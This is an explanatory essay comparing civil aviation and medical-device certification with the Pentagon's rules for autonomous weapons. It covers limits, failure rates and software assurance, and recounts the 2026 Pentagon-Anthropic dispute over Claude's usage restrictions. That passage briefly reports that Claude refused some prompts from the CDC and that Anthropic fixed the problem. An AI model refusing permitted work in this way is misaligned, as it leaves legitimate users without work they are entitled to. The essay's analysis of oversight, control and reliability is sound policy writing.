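A built-in limit works only while the machine can measure what it limits. On 1 June 2009, ice blocked the speed probes of Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330 over the Atlantic. When the speed readings became inconsistent, the autopilot disconnected and the software dropped some of its protections. The crew, startled at night and in cloud, stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died. The aircraft was designed to hand control back to the crew when its data was bad. That design was defensible,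 but it depended on the crew working out what had gone wrong within a minute or so.

### Indications for use, and doctors who go beyond them

A medical device's limits are mostly set in writing. The maker proposes the indications for use, which name the condition the device is for and the patients it suits. The labelling adds instructions, warnings and cases in which doctors should not use the device. The program for diabetic eye disease mentioned earlier, which the FDA authorised in 2018 as IDx-DR, is for adults with diabetes who have not been diagnosed with the eye disease, and for pictures from one model of camera. The maker had tested it on such patients. The labelling advises against using it in pregnancy, when the disease can progress very fast. The software also checks whether each picture is good enough to read and prompts for another if not.

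A broader indication brings more customers but needs more evidence, so the maker must decide how much to claim. The FDA can refuse the claim or narrow it. If the maker then promotes the device for something else, the government can prosecute the maker. A doctor can legally use the device for something else, though the patient can sue if that choice was careless.

An approval may not cover the way a device is actually used, as happened with a set of bone screws in the 1980s. Their maker, AcroMed, twice asked the FDA to clear them for spinal surgery, and the agency twice refused. The company then applied for clearance to use them in the long bones of the arms and legs, and the FDA agreed in 1986. Surgeons put the screws in spines. Thousands of patients sued, and in 2001 the Supreme Court ruled against them in *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee*, treating off-label use as a necessary consequence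 of regulating devices without regulating doctors. The surgeons were not simply wrong, because in 1998 the FDA accepted screws of this type for several spinal conditions. But for the twelve years before that, a patient who asked whether the screws had FDA clearance could truthfully have been told yes, even though the clearance did not cover spinal surgery.

Congress has since narrowed the gap slightly. If the FDA thinks doctors are likely to use a newly cleared device for an unlisted purpose and that this could cause harm, it can require a warning on the label, but it still can't stop doctors from using the device that way.

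### Limits that the commander fills in

The Department of Defense's 2023 directive requires limits whose values are unknown when officials approve a weapon, a kind of limit that neither civil field uses much. Testing, training and doctrine must give sufficient confidence that the weapon will complete its engagements within a time, an area and other relevant environmental and operational constraints that match the intentions of its commander and operator. A weapon that cannot do this must end the engagement or get further operator input before continuing.

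The senior reviewers and the commanders therefore have a sensible division of labour. The reviewers certify that the weapon can keep to a boundary, and each commander sets that boundary for the mission. The commander can't change the outer limits, because the reviewers approve the weapon for particular missions, environments, targets and expected countermeasures, and commanders must use it in a manner consistent with its testing and approval.

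The clause sets no maximum area or duration. In his June letter to the defense secretary, Gallego (2026) wrote that the directive ensures autonomous weapons are "geographically delimited in use". This is accurate only in that someone has to intend an area. A commander who intends a nine-hour search over a whole province satisfies the clause, although the law of war may still forbid the attack. The Red Cross proposals would instead cap area, duration and number of strikes for everyone.

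The official understanding of human judgment depends heavily on the limits the commander sets. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that the phrase requires a person to assess the operational environment and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate without manual control. The directive doesn't require that person to record the area, the time or the reasons, so an investigator may have to reconstruct the limits from orders and memories.

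The stop-or-ask rule has the weakness that Flight 447 exposed. A weapon can compare its clock and its position with the commander's limits, at least until an enemy jams satellite navigation. But a radar-hunting seeker cannot measure a limit such as "only while no civilians are within 200 metres", so the weapon would cross it without stopping or asking. Asking also requires a working radio link and an operator with the time and information to answer.

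Some limits exist only in procedures. The directive classes certain homing missiles that find their target after launch as semi-autonomous, provided that tactics and procedures maximize the chance that the seeker detects only the chosen targets when it switches on. The missile doesn't need any feature that enforces this. If the crew fire it at the wrong moment, it selects its own target, yet the classification still exempts it from senior review.

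The directive relies mainly on the chain of command to check compliance. Before formal development, the senior reviewers verify that the design meets the time-and-area clause. The list of items they must verify before fielding does not repeat that clause, but they must confirm that tests have shown the system allows appropriate judgment and lawful use, and that someone is monitoring for changes in how and where people use it. An outsider should ask for results from a test in which the weapon reached the edge of its area and stopped.

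Congress gets some information by law. The secretary must notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive and, until the end of 2029, send them a yearly report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The Senate committee's draft defence bill would go further by requiring systems to keep records of target-selection data and logic, according to the Arms Control Association. Such records would help reviewers check whether a weapon stayed within its limits, roughly as a flight data recorder does for an aircraft's speed limit.

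### Limits against an enemy

Aviation authorities derive their gust requirements from decades of in-flight measurements. Weather does not adapt to an aircraft's weaknesses, so a limit based on past weather remains a fair guide to future weather, apart from slow changes in the climate.

Suppose a weapon mistakes one model of lorry for a missile launcher, and one lorry in a thousand is that model. The weapon then misidentifies 0.1% of lorries in ordinary traffic, and an approver might accept that error rate. An enemy who discovers which model it is can send twenty of them down the road, and the weapon will misidentify all twenty. The error rate depends on the traffic as well as the weapon, so the enemy can raise it without altering the weapon or moving it outside its approved terrain.

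Ramos describes a ruined street in which fighters camouflage themselves and a child crouching at the roadside might be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. He argues that machines struggle to interpret such scenes because they lack judgment, and that more data will not fix this. That may be too strong, given how fast the machines have improved. Even if he is wrong, it is hard to certify a system for use in that street, because a certificate needs a description of the operating conditions and the people there have a reason to make that description inaccurate.

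The directive takes this more seriously than its critics sometimes acknowledge. Systems must function as anticipated against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Its definition of failure includes jamming, spoofing and decoys, so a developer cannot blame the enemy when a trick succeeds. Reviewers check that the test plans cover possible enemy action before development begins, and that the tests did so before the weapon is fielded. They must also see a demonstration that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

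The directive still lets testers choose which countermeasures count as realistic, and an enemy adapts mainly after it has met the weapon. A useful test would give an independent team the weapon's specifications, a budget and several weeks to defeat it, then let the developers respond and the team try again. The directive permits such a test, but a test against a fixed list of decoys could also satisfy it. The Senate draft would put the adaptive-adversary standard into law and have the Pentagon's operational test office apply it. The Pentagon's budget request for the year would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

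Tight limits also have a drawback in war that they lack in civil life. An airliner that turns back from fog arrives late, but a weapon that stops whenever its readings are doubtful can be made useless by an enemy who creates doubt, perhaps with a few cheap jammers. The directive's definition of minimising failure reflects this pressure, since it does not mean cutting risk to the lowest level by never engaging. Commanders will therefore want loose limits where the enemy is working hardest to confuse the system.

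Gallego warned that an adversary might deliberately provoke an American system into killing allied troops or local civilians, because the host country could then withdraw the bases or overflight rights on which American forces depend. A test that measures only how often decoys draw fire away from real targets would not cover this tactic.

### The Pentagon, Anthropic and the right to set limits

In the civil regimes, the company that makes a product drafts its limits. In 2026 the Pentagon and its supplier Anthropic fought over whether a maker of military AI may set any limits at all. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's language model, Claude, since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the dispute. Anthropic's terms for defence work had always prohibited lethal autonomous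 warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told the company to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two.

Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that one reason was that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake might cause. He said the company was speaking from its knowledge of how its models fail, not second-guessing military operations. Anthropic also feared that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended, and thought that AI had made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Amodei offered to help the department move to another supplier.

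Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, had ordered in January that every departmental contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" term. He argued that elected leaders and the chain of command decide how the military fights, and that a supplier's terms of service must not give it a veto. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, feared that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. He also said the company had proposed at a December meeting that officials call it in real time to ask for an exception. A defense official told NOTUS that responsibility for lawful use rests with the operator and the chain of command, not with the software. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from a pro-Trump think tank, argued that a company may decline government business, but that a vendor of mission-critical AI creates operational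 uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful uses.

The worry about veto power is reasonable. A unit cannot plan around software that may stop working because its maker changes its mind, and calling the company during a raid is a poor way to settle a question about use. But there was little evidence that Anthropic had such power. The court found it undisputed that the company could not access, alter or shut down a deployed model, or see the department's prompts. The two restrictions existed only in the contract. By then the government had backed away from its argument about hidden access and relied mainly on its lack of trust in the company.

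On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. Judge Rita Lin ruled in California on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, but on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under another statute. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the majority accepted the Pentagon's reasons for doubting that it could depend on Claude in combat, which were the model's built-in limits and the unsettled contract between the two sides. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, did not think the statute covered a contractor that is open about the restrictions it enforces. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court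 to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed it as ongoing in November.

Judge Gregory Katsas of the appeals court wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to block work the department considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). People can read and disobey a contract clause, as they can a cockpit placard, but a refusal trained into a model is built in, like the A320's speed protection. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. A buyer is entitled to know about every built-in limit before it relies on a system. The department and its cloud providers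 test each new Claude model before operational use, which is the natural time to find these limits.

Both sides also drew on the model's unpredictability. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in May, Katsas and another judge suggested that this unpredictability helped to justify treating the model as a risk. Anthropic argued that Claude should not be put in charge of weapons because nobody could rely on what it would do. A regulator who heard this from both the maker and the buyer would approve a narrow use or none.

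The White House's June memorandum settled part of the dispute. It directs agencies to ensure, by contract or other means, that no company can disable a system the military depends on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. It also directs them, with limited waivers, to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* points out that the memorandum settles who controls a deployed system but not who has the authority to say what it may be used for.

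Civil certification has a counterpart to Anthropic's reliability argument, but not to its argument that surveillance law is out of date. Airbus proposes an aircraft's speed limit because Airbus did the tests. The authority can lower the limit, but neither the authority nor an airline can make Airbus vouch for a speed it has not shown to be safe. A device maker likewise can't be forced to claim a use it considers unproven. But the limits in a flight manual have to concern safe operation, so Airbus could not use the manual to forbid carrying soldiers. A company can still raise the surveillance objection when it negotiates a contract, and the customer can buy elsewhere.

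The Pentagon's position is closest to that of a doctor who uses a device off-label, because it wanted to buy a product and use it, on its own responsibility, in ways the maker would not endorse. Civil aviation practice also supports the Pentagon on exceptions, because an airline can apply to the FAA for a special permit to fly a damaged aircraft to a repair base, and the maker has no veto. But before a doctor departs from a device's label, a separate agency has reviewed the device for at least one use, and the patient can refuse. In this dispute, the same department was the buyer, the user and the authority that approves weapons.

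A contract that permits "any lawful use" also doesn't define an intended use. The ethical principles that the directive applies to AI in weapons call for "explicit, well-defined uses" and for testing within them. Under a broad contract, the department can still write a narrow intended use for each system it builds. In April the Congressional Research Service knew of no public evidence that the department was using Claude or any other frontier model inside an autonomous weapon. If the department does so under an "any lawful use" contract, an assessor should ask for the department's own statement of intended targets, places and conditions, and for whatever the maker told it about the model's failures.

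## Grading the harm and setting a tolerable failure rate

Once a maker has written down the intended use, engineers can work out what would happen if the product did that job badly. Regulators demand more work where the harm would be greater. An airliner's flight controls get years of analysis. If its film system fails, passengers only lose their entertainment, so the maker has to show little more than that the system can't interfere with anything important.

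### One failure in a billion hours

In aviation, engineers consider what would happen if each function of the aircraft were lost or worked incorrectly. They sort the results, which regulators call failure conditions, into five categories by severity. Federal rule 25.1309 limits how often the serious ones may occur, and the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) gives numbers for those limits. The category is also used to assign a software level under DO-178C, the 2011 standard developers use to show aviation authorities that airborne software is fit for its safety role.

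| Failure condition | Worst effect | Permitted probability per flight hour | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in 1 billion | A |
| Hazardous | Death or serious injury to a few people, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | About 1 in 10 million | B |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 | C |
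| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, some discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | E |

Each probability is an average per flight hour. Engineers estimate how many times the failure will happen over the lives of all aircraft of the type, then divide by the total hours those aircraft will fly. A fleet of 1,000 airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, would log 90 million hours. At one in a billion per flight hour, a particular catastrophic failure has about a 9% chance of ever happening to that fleet.

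The figure comes from British regulators' work on Concorde in the 1960s. They estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours and guessed that faults in aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They therefore wanted all of Concorde's systems together to cause fewer than one severe accident per ten million flight hours. Adding up every hazard proved impractical, so they assumed there were at most a hundred ways for the systems to cause a catastrophe and gave each an equal share of that limit.

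That method of choosing a number is rough, but regulators fixed the number before any later applicant's results came in and have since been able to check it against decades of flying. The FAA has kept the figure because the safety of aircraft in service has stayed acceptable. It also warns that its figures are not accident-rate goals, and that a good calculation is no reason to accept a failure that experience shows can happen.

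The FAA also prohibits designs in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe, however unlikely engineers think that failure is. It treats several failures as one unless the applicant can show that they are independent. If an aircraft has three speed probes and each fails once in 10,000 hours, multiplying the rates gives a one-in-a-trillion chance of losing all three in the same hour. That figure is correct only if the probes fail for unrelated reasons. On Air France Flight 447, ice from the same cloud blocked more than one probe.

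Software makes this worse because every copy contains the same mistakes, so a backup computer running the same program will go wrong on the same input. Engineers can test a simple system exhaustively, but a complex one has too many possible states. The FAA therefore accepts "development assurance", a planned process for finding and correcting mistakes. The process must be stricter where the harm would be worse, and it is strictest for level A software. DO-178C attaches no failure rate to any level, so meeting level A does not show that a program fails at most once in a billion hours.

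Setting the right tolerable failure rate depends on grading the harm correctly, which often depends on what engineers expect pilots to do. The FAA does not think anyone can yet put a useful probability on crew error. If specialists conclude that the crew will recognise a warning and have time to act, the analysis may assume that the crew will respond successfully. Boeing wrongly made such an assumption about how pilots would respond to the 737 MAX's automatic trim.

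### How medical regulators grade devices

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by the controls needed to give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. Class I devices, such as elastic bandages, need only meet general rules on matters such as manufacturing quality. Class II devices, such as infusion pumps, must also meet special controls, which may include particular tests or labelling, and most need 510(k) clearance. Class III devices, such as implanted defibrillators, sustain life or carry the greatest risks, and normally need premarket approval. The class depends on the intended use as well as the device itself. Until 2016, for example, spinal screws of the kind described earlier were in class II for some conditions and class III for others.

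The international standard IEC 62304 grades device software on a separate scale. Class A software cannot contribute to an unacceptable risk of injury, class B software could contribute to a minor injury, and class C software could contribute to death or serious injury. When choosing the class, developers must assume the software will fail, so they can't lower the grade by expressing confidence in their code. They can count only safeguards outside the software. A pump program that could deliver a fatal dose is in class C unless something separate, such as a mechanical limiter, prevents that dose.

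Device makers manage the wider risks under another standard, ISO 14971. They list the hazards, estimate how likely and how severe each harm is, and compare the results with criteria they wrote beforehand. They have to reduce a risk through safer design if they can, then through guards or alarms, and only then through warnings. They weigh the remaining risk against the medical benefit and keep collecting information once the device is on sale.

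ISO 14971 sets no fixed failure rate like aviation's one in a billion. The maker proposes what is acceptable, and the FDA can disagree. This suits medicine because a heart valve that kills one patient in fifty during surgery might be a good product if the disease would otherwise kill half of them within a year. The same death rate would be unacceptable for a hearing aid. A government that wants a context-dependent standard for weapons therefore has a civil precedent, but device makers still have to write down their criteria before they see how the product performs.

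### The Pentagon's risk matrix

The American armed forces have their own system-safety standard, *MIL-STD-882E*, which the Pentagon issued in 2012. Directive 3000.09 requires developers of autonomous weapons to follow it. Developers grade each possible mishap by its severity and by its probability over the life of one item, such as a missile or vehicle. The standard suggests the figures in this table, but a programme may choose others.

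| Probability over an item's life | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (1 in 10 or more) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (1 in 100 to 1 in 10) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (1 in a million to 1 in 1,000) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (under 1 in a million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

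A mishap is catastrophic if it causes a death, a permanent total disability, or a loss of at least $10 million. Fifty deaths therefore get the same rating as one death or the loss of a $10 million drone. This is workable for sorting engineering hazards, but it is a crude measure of harm to civilians.

MIL-STD-882E allows a risk anywhere in the matrix to be accepted, but the risk level determines who must accept it. The programme manager accepts low and medium risks, a more senior programme executive accepts serious ones, and the service's top acquisition official accepts high ones. A representative of the users must also agree to serious and high risks. The aviation rule, by contrast, denies a certificate to an aircraft with too high a risk of catastrophe. There is a case for the military approach, since armed forces sometimes have good reasons to accept dangers that an airline may not. But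 a weapon can comply fully with the standard and still carry a high risk, so an outsider should ask where in the matrix each hazard ended up and who accepted the risk.

The standard handles software separately. In a passage quoted by LDRA, which sells software-testing tools, the standard states that software reliability cannot be estimated in the same way as hardware reliability. Developers instead put software in one of five categories according to how much control it has.

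- **Autonomous:** the software controls dangerous hardware, and nobody can detect a problem and intervene in time.
- **Semi-autonomous:** an independent safeguard or an operator has time to step in.
- **Redundant fault tolerant:** the software's command needs something or someone else to complete it, or there are independent backups.
- **Influential:** the software only supplies information that people use in making decisions.
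- **No safety impact:** the software has no control over dangerous hardware and supplies no safety-related information.

The software's category and the severity of the harm it could cause determine which safety analyses and tests it needs. If a mistake could kill someone, autonomous and semi-autonomous software needs analysis of its requirements, architecture, design and code, as well as in-depth safety tests. Influential software that could also cause a death needs the tests but no analysis of the detailed design or code. A team that skips the required work for the most critical software must record the hazard as high risk. The Joint Services Software Safety Authorities' *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018) gives the services guidance on carrying out these tasks.

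A decision-support system that recommends targets might be classed as "influential", since a person decides what to attack. That classification is fair if the person really checks the recommendations. If operators approve nearly all of them within seconds, the software has much more control than its category suggests, and the work its developers did for that category was too little. Boeing's assumption about pilots had the same weakness. Only observing real operators can show whether it matters in a particular unit.

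### How much a clean test record proves

Running the system many times and counting the failures would be simpler, and it works well for modest targets. Suppose a weapon fails with probability *p* in each trial and the trials are independent. The chance that all *n* trials succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which that chance falls to 5%, because any higher failure rate would make a record with no failures less than 5% likely. Since ln 0.05 ≈ −3 and, for small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*, the bound is about 3/*n*.

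Fifty firings without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below 6%. Showing that it is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, or about 4,700 if one trial fails. If engineers then change the software to fix the fault, strictly they have to start the trials again, because the earlier ones tested a different product.

By the same formula, showing a failure rate of one in a billion hours requires about three billion hours without a failure, or roughly 340,000 years. A thousand computers running side by side would need about 340 years.

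Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA made this argument in a 1993 paper on the infeasibility of quantifying the reliability of life-critical software. They also addressed an obvious workaround, in which separate teams write several versions of a program and the versions vote. Engineers could then multiply the versions' modest failure rates to get a tiny one, but only by assuming that the versions fail independently, and confirming independence at such low rates would also require impossibly long tests. The assumption is doubtful anyway, since programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases.

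Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini of City University in London reached a similar conclusion in the same year in a different way. They showed that someone who starts with no strong opinion about a program and sees it run for some time without failing should give it only about an even chance of running that long again without failing. For example, a thousand hours without failure justify moderate confidence in the next thousand hours but hardly any in the next billion.

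Regulators have responded by demanding evidence that the requirements were right, that the code meets them, and that some independent part of the aircraft will limit the effects of any mistake that slips through. Littlewood and Strigini were cautious about this evidence too, because nobody knows how to calculate a failure rate from the quality of a design process. Aviation software's good record is somewhat reassuring, but regulators learned of it only after allowing the aircraft to fly.

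Weapons rarely have failure-rate targets as strict as one in a billion, so testing can supply more of the evidence. The trials still have to resemble the intended use and differ from each other. If a seeker passes a test against the same decoy on the same range 3,000 times, the evidence is closer to that from one trial. Simulation can supply millions of varied cases cheaply, but someone must then show that the simulated roads, weather and people are realistic enough. Evidence about the design is also harder to get for machine-learned software, because engineers can inspect the training process but can't trace each decision to a written requirement.

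### What counts as a failure when harm is the purpose

Unlike an aircraft, a weapon can kill someone without having failed, so its testers have to define failure before they can count it. MIL-STD-882E defines a mishap in terms of unintentional death, injury or damage, which excludes an intended hit. The Department of Defense directive defines an "unintended engagement" as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. The term includes civilian harm beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow.

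By that definition, a weapon could have no unintended engagements and still kill civilians, as long as the deaths stayed within the limits its commander had lawfully accepted. This follows from the law of war, but readers could mistake the failure rate for a civilian casualty rate.

Intention is also hard to use in a test. The pilots who shot down the two Black Hawks in 1994 intended to hit those helicopters but did not intend to hit American ones. If a commander sets a weapon to attack any missile launcher in a valley and it destroys a crane lorry that looks like one, the weapon may have followed its programmed description exactly. A useful test would still count this as a failure, because the description was only a means of finding launchers. Testers therefore need a list of what was actually in each test scene, independent of the software's target description.

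A weapon can also fail by not firing. On 17 May 1987 an Iraqi jet hit the American frigate *Stark* with two missiles in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors. The crew had left the ship's Phalanx gun on standby. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser *Vincennes*, in the same waters, shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Its crew had mistaken the airliner for an attacking fighter, even though the ship's system showed it climbing. Making a weapon or a crew quicker to fire will generally reduce the first kind of error and increase the second. An approver therefore needs a separate figure for each error, as doctors do when they set a defibrillator.

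The unit in which an error rate is measured can matter as much as the figure. Suppose a weapon wrongly classifies one civilian vehicle in 1,000 as a launcher and correctly identifies nine launchers out of ten. During a long search, it passes 2,000 civilian vehicles and ten launchers. On average, it will attack nine launchers and two civilian vehicles. A developer could truthfully report an error rate of 0.1% per civilian vehicle or 18% per attack. An approver should ask for the rate per attack and the mix of traffic used to calculate it.

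### Thresholds that nobody has published

Directive 3000.09 sets no numerical failure rate. Developers must reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels", and the planned tests must meet a standard that fits the possible consequences. Aviation certification also matches its standard to the consequences, but it gives the tolerable failure rates in a table.

The directive makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing research priorities for autonomy, including "the establishment of minimum thresholds of risk and reliability". Listing these as a research priority suggests the department lacked satisfactory thresholds in 2023. The directive sets no deadline for them, and none appear to be public. The same official must oversee "concrete, testable requirements" for all the parts of these weapons that do not use AI. For the AI parts, the nearest equivalent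 is a duty to help write testable requirements for the department's ethical principles, such as reliability and traceability.

Some vagueness is deliberate. Tan treats the "appropriate" level of human judgment as a calculation of risk that depends on the weapon's function and environment, the time available and the ways it might fail. That justifies different thresholds for a ship's gun and a drone over a town, but it doesn't justify having none, since aviation sets limits that differ by a factor of a million between minor and catastrophic failures. Classified thresholds may exist, and an enemy could exploit some of them, but a government could still publish its method and show the numbers to a committee of legislators with security clearance.

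In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) argue that this gap is letting the AI industry decide how much risk is tolerable. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. They draw on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found risk analysis during the Cold War. Starr thought that in a democracy engineers should measure a risk and let society's representatives decide whether to accept it. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, similar to the risks of ordinary life.

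Khlaaf and West think that AI companies and some AI safety groups have reversed this by invoking a race with China to justify rapid military adoption. They also object to using general tests of a model's capabilities as evidence of safety, and point out that aviation authorities certify a particular vehicle design, not vehicles in general. They want military AI to meet thresholds like those for other dangerous systems. One of the scales they give has four grades for safety functions. The lowest grade allows a function to fail 1% to 10% of the times it is needed, and the highest allows it to fail 0.001% to 0.01% of those times.

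They are right that the people who sell a system should not choose its acceptable death rate. But much of their evidence concerns loose terminology and missing thresholds, which doesn't show that officials relaxed a stricter military number. Their scale also can't be transferred directly to a targeting system, because a grade that suits an emergency shut-off valve might be far too weak for a weapon that examines thousands of vehicles.

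Supporters of faster adoption reply that waiting also kills people. In a March 2018 working paper for the treaty talks, the United States argued that autonomy in weapons could make strikes more accurate and reduce civilian casualties. If so, each year of extra testing leaves soldiers and civilians with the older, worse method. The June memorandum's aims include removing barriers to rapid deployment as well as making AI reliable and controllable (Small Wars Journal, 2026).

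The argument is sound, and the *Vincennes* shows how badly people can perform. But the argument depends on evidence that the new system is better, and that evidence comes from the tests its supporters want to shorten. The FDA took a similar risk in March 2020, when it let companies sell COVID-19 antibody tests without prior authorisation. Many of the tests were inaccurate, and in May the agency set minimum levels of accuracy and required makers to apply for emergency authorisation.

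One compromise, proposed by Cummings, is to require a weapon to do better than trained people at the same task. Khlaaf and West reject average human performance as a safety threshold because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. Their objection is persuasive because average performance doesn't show whether failures will happen together. A tired crew's mistake is limited to that crew, whereas a thousand copies of one program may all attack the same kind of ambulance on the same morning.

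Still, comparing the software with people is practical, because the testing would take months rather than 340,000 years. Testers can show crews and software the same recorded scenes, with known answers and plenty of decoys. If the crews misidentify 2% of the targets, about 150 varied trials without an error would show with 95% confidence that the software's rate is lower. The approvers could then set a separate limit for the errors they fear most, such as attacks on ambulances, and pay people to search for conditions in which those errors cluster.

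If commanders cannot wait even that long, they can use the system provisionally and in fewer places. The FDA's emergency authorisations are somewhat similar, since they lapse when the emergency declaration ends and the agency can revoke them sooner. Directive 3000.09 sets no expiry date for the deputy secretary's urgent-need waivers.

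## Producing the evidence for flight software

Because testing alone cannot show that a catastrophic software failure is rare enough, the developer gives the authority a record of how its engineers wrote and checked the program. The standard DO-178C defines what that record must show. The FAA and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) both accept it as a way to comply with their rules. Under EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, a developer that uses DO-178C should satisfy every objective for its software's level.

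An objective is a result, such as source code that complies with the design. The developer chooses how to achieve it. The totals in this table come from *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025).

| Software level | Objectives | Objectives that require independence | How much of the code the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
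| A | 71 | 30 | Every condition, shown to affect the result |
| B | 69 | 18 | Every decision, with both outcomes |
| C | 62 | 5 | Every statement |
| D | 26 | 2 | No requirement |

Independence means that someone other than the author does the checking, though that person may be an immediate colleague. At levels C and D, only the quality-assurance objectives require it, so programmers may review their own code. Level E software does not have to meet any objectives.

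Outsiders can't easily look up these objectives because RTCA, the American body that publishes DO-178C, does not make the standard freely available. *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019) reports that its researchers joined RTCA to get access. The objectives are in tables at the back of the standard. *Beyond Tradition* (2023) reports that the standard warns against using these tables as checklists because they omit some of its requirements.

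Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), computer scientists who have worked on safety-critical systems for more than 35 years, point out in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that the FAA certifies only aircraft, engines and propellers. It accepts software only as part of a particular function in a particular aircraft. The phrase "DO-178C certified" is therefore misleading when a supplier uses it to advertise software for a drone or a weapon.

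### From the plan to the final summary

An airliner's engines can reverse their thrust to slow it after landing. A thrust reverser that deploys in flight can destroy the aircraft, so the software that permits deployment would probably be level A.

The developer first writes a plan for the authority that describes what the software does, its level, how the team will meet each objective, and anything unusual, such as an unfamiliar tool. The authority can then object to the approach before the team has spent years on it. Further plans cover development, verification, configuration management and quality assurance.

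Engineers then turn the system requirements into high-level software requirements. One might be that the reversers may deploy only if the pilot has pulled the lever and at least one of the two main landing-gear legs is compressed. *Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance* (2025) lists the seven objectives for checking high-level requirements. The requirements must comply with the system requirements, be traceable to them, be accurate and consistent, suit the computer that will run the software, be verifiable, follow the project's own standards, and use accurate algorithms. A requirement that the reversers deploy "promptly" would fail because no tester could say whether the software met it.

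Low-level requirements are detailed enough for a programmer to code from. The software might have to read each leg's sensor every 20 milliseconds and treat the leg as compressed only after three readings in a row show compression. The system requirements don't specify three readings; the designers added them so that a flicker in the signal would not count as a landing. DO-178C calls this a derived requirement, and the team must send it to the safety engineers because it slightly delays the reversers. In a targeting program, the confidence score at which the software reports a launcher could also be a derived requirement. A programmer might choose 80% because it worked well on the test images, but that choice also affects how many civilian lorries the software reports as launchers.

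The team links each requirement to the code that implements it and to the tests that check it. They follow the links from the requirements to find any that were forgotten, and from the code back to the requirements to find code that no requirement calls for, such as a leftover maintenance mode that ignores the landing-gear sensors.

Reviewers read the design and the code. Testers write tests from the requirements, because a test written from the code could repeat the programmer's mistake. They include abnormal cases, such as a sensor that sends an impossible value, and run some of the tests on the type of computer the aircraft will carry. They then measure which parts of the code the tests ran. If the tests missed a part, either a test or a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there.

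Configuration management keeps track of which version of each file the team reviewed, tested and delivered. It also covers the data loaded with the program, because an aircraft can crash when that data is missing even if the code is correct. On 9 May 2015 an Airbus A400M military transport crashed near Seville on its first flight after three of its four engines stopped responding normally to the crew. Four of the six people on board died. Reuters reported that technicians had accidentally wiped calibration data while installing the engine software.

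Quality-assurance staff check that the team followed its plans, and they need enough power to get problems corrected. At the end, the developer sends the certification authority an index of the exact files that make up the product and a summary of how the team met the plan. The summary also lists known faults remaining in the software, with the reasons for thinking them safe. A defence ministry that cites its testing should be able to show something similar to a legislator with security clearance.

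### Testing each condition

The level A coverage rule is called modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC. A condition is a single true-or-false input, and a decision combines conditions into one result. Tests must make every condition and every decision come out both true and false, and show that each condition can change the result by itself.

The reverser rule has the form "A and (B or C)", where A means the pilot has pulled the lever, B means the left leg is compressed, and C means the right leg is compressed. The three conditions have eight possible combinations, but four tests are enough.

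| Case | A: lever pulled | B: left leg compressed | C: right leg compressed | Reversers may deploy | In the set of four tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | True | True | Yes | |
| 2 | True | True | False | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | True | False | True | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | True | False | False | No | Yes |
| 5 | False | True | True | No | |
| 6 | False | True | False | No | Yes |
| 7 | False | False | True | No | |
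| 8 | False | False | False | No | |

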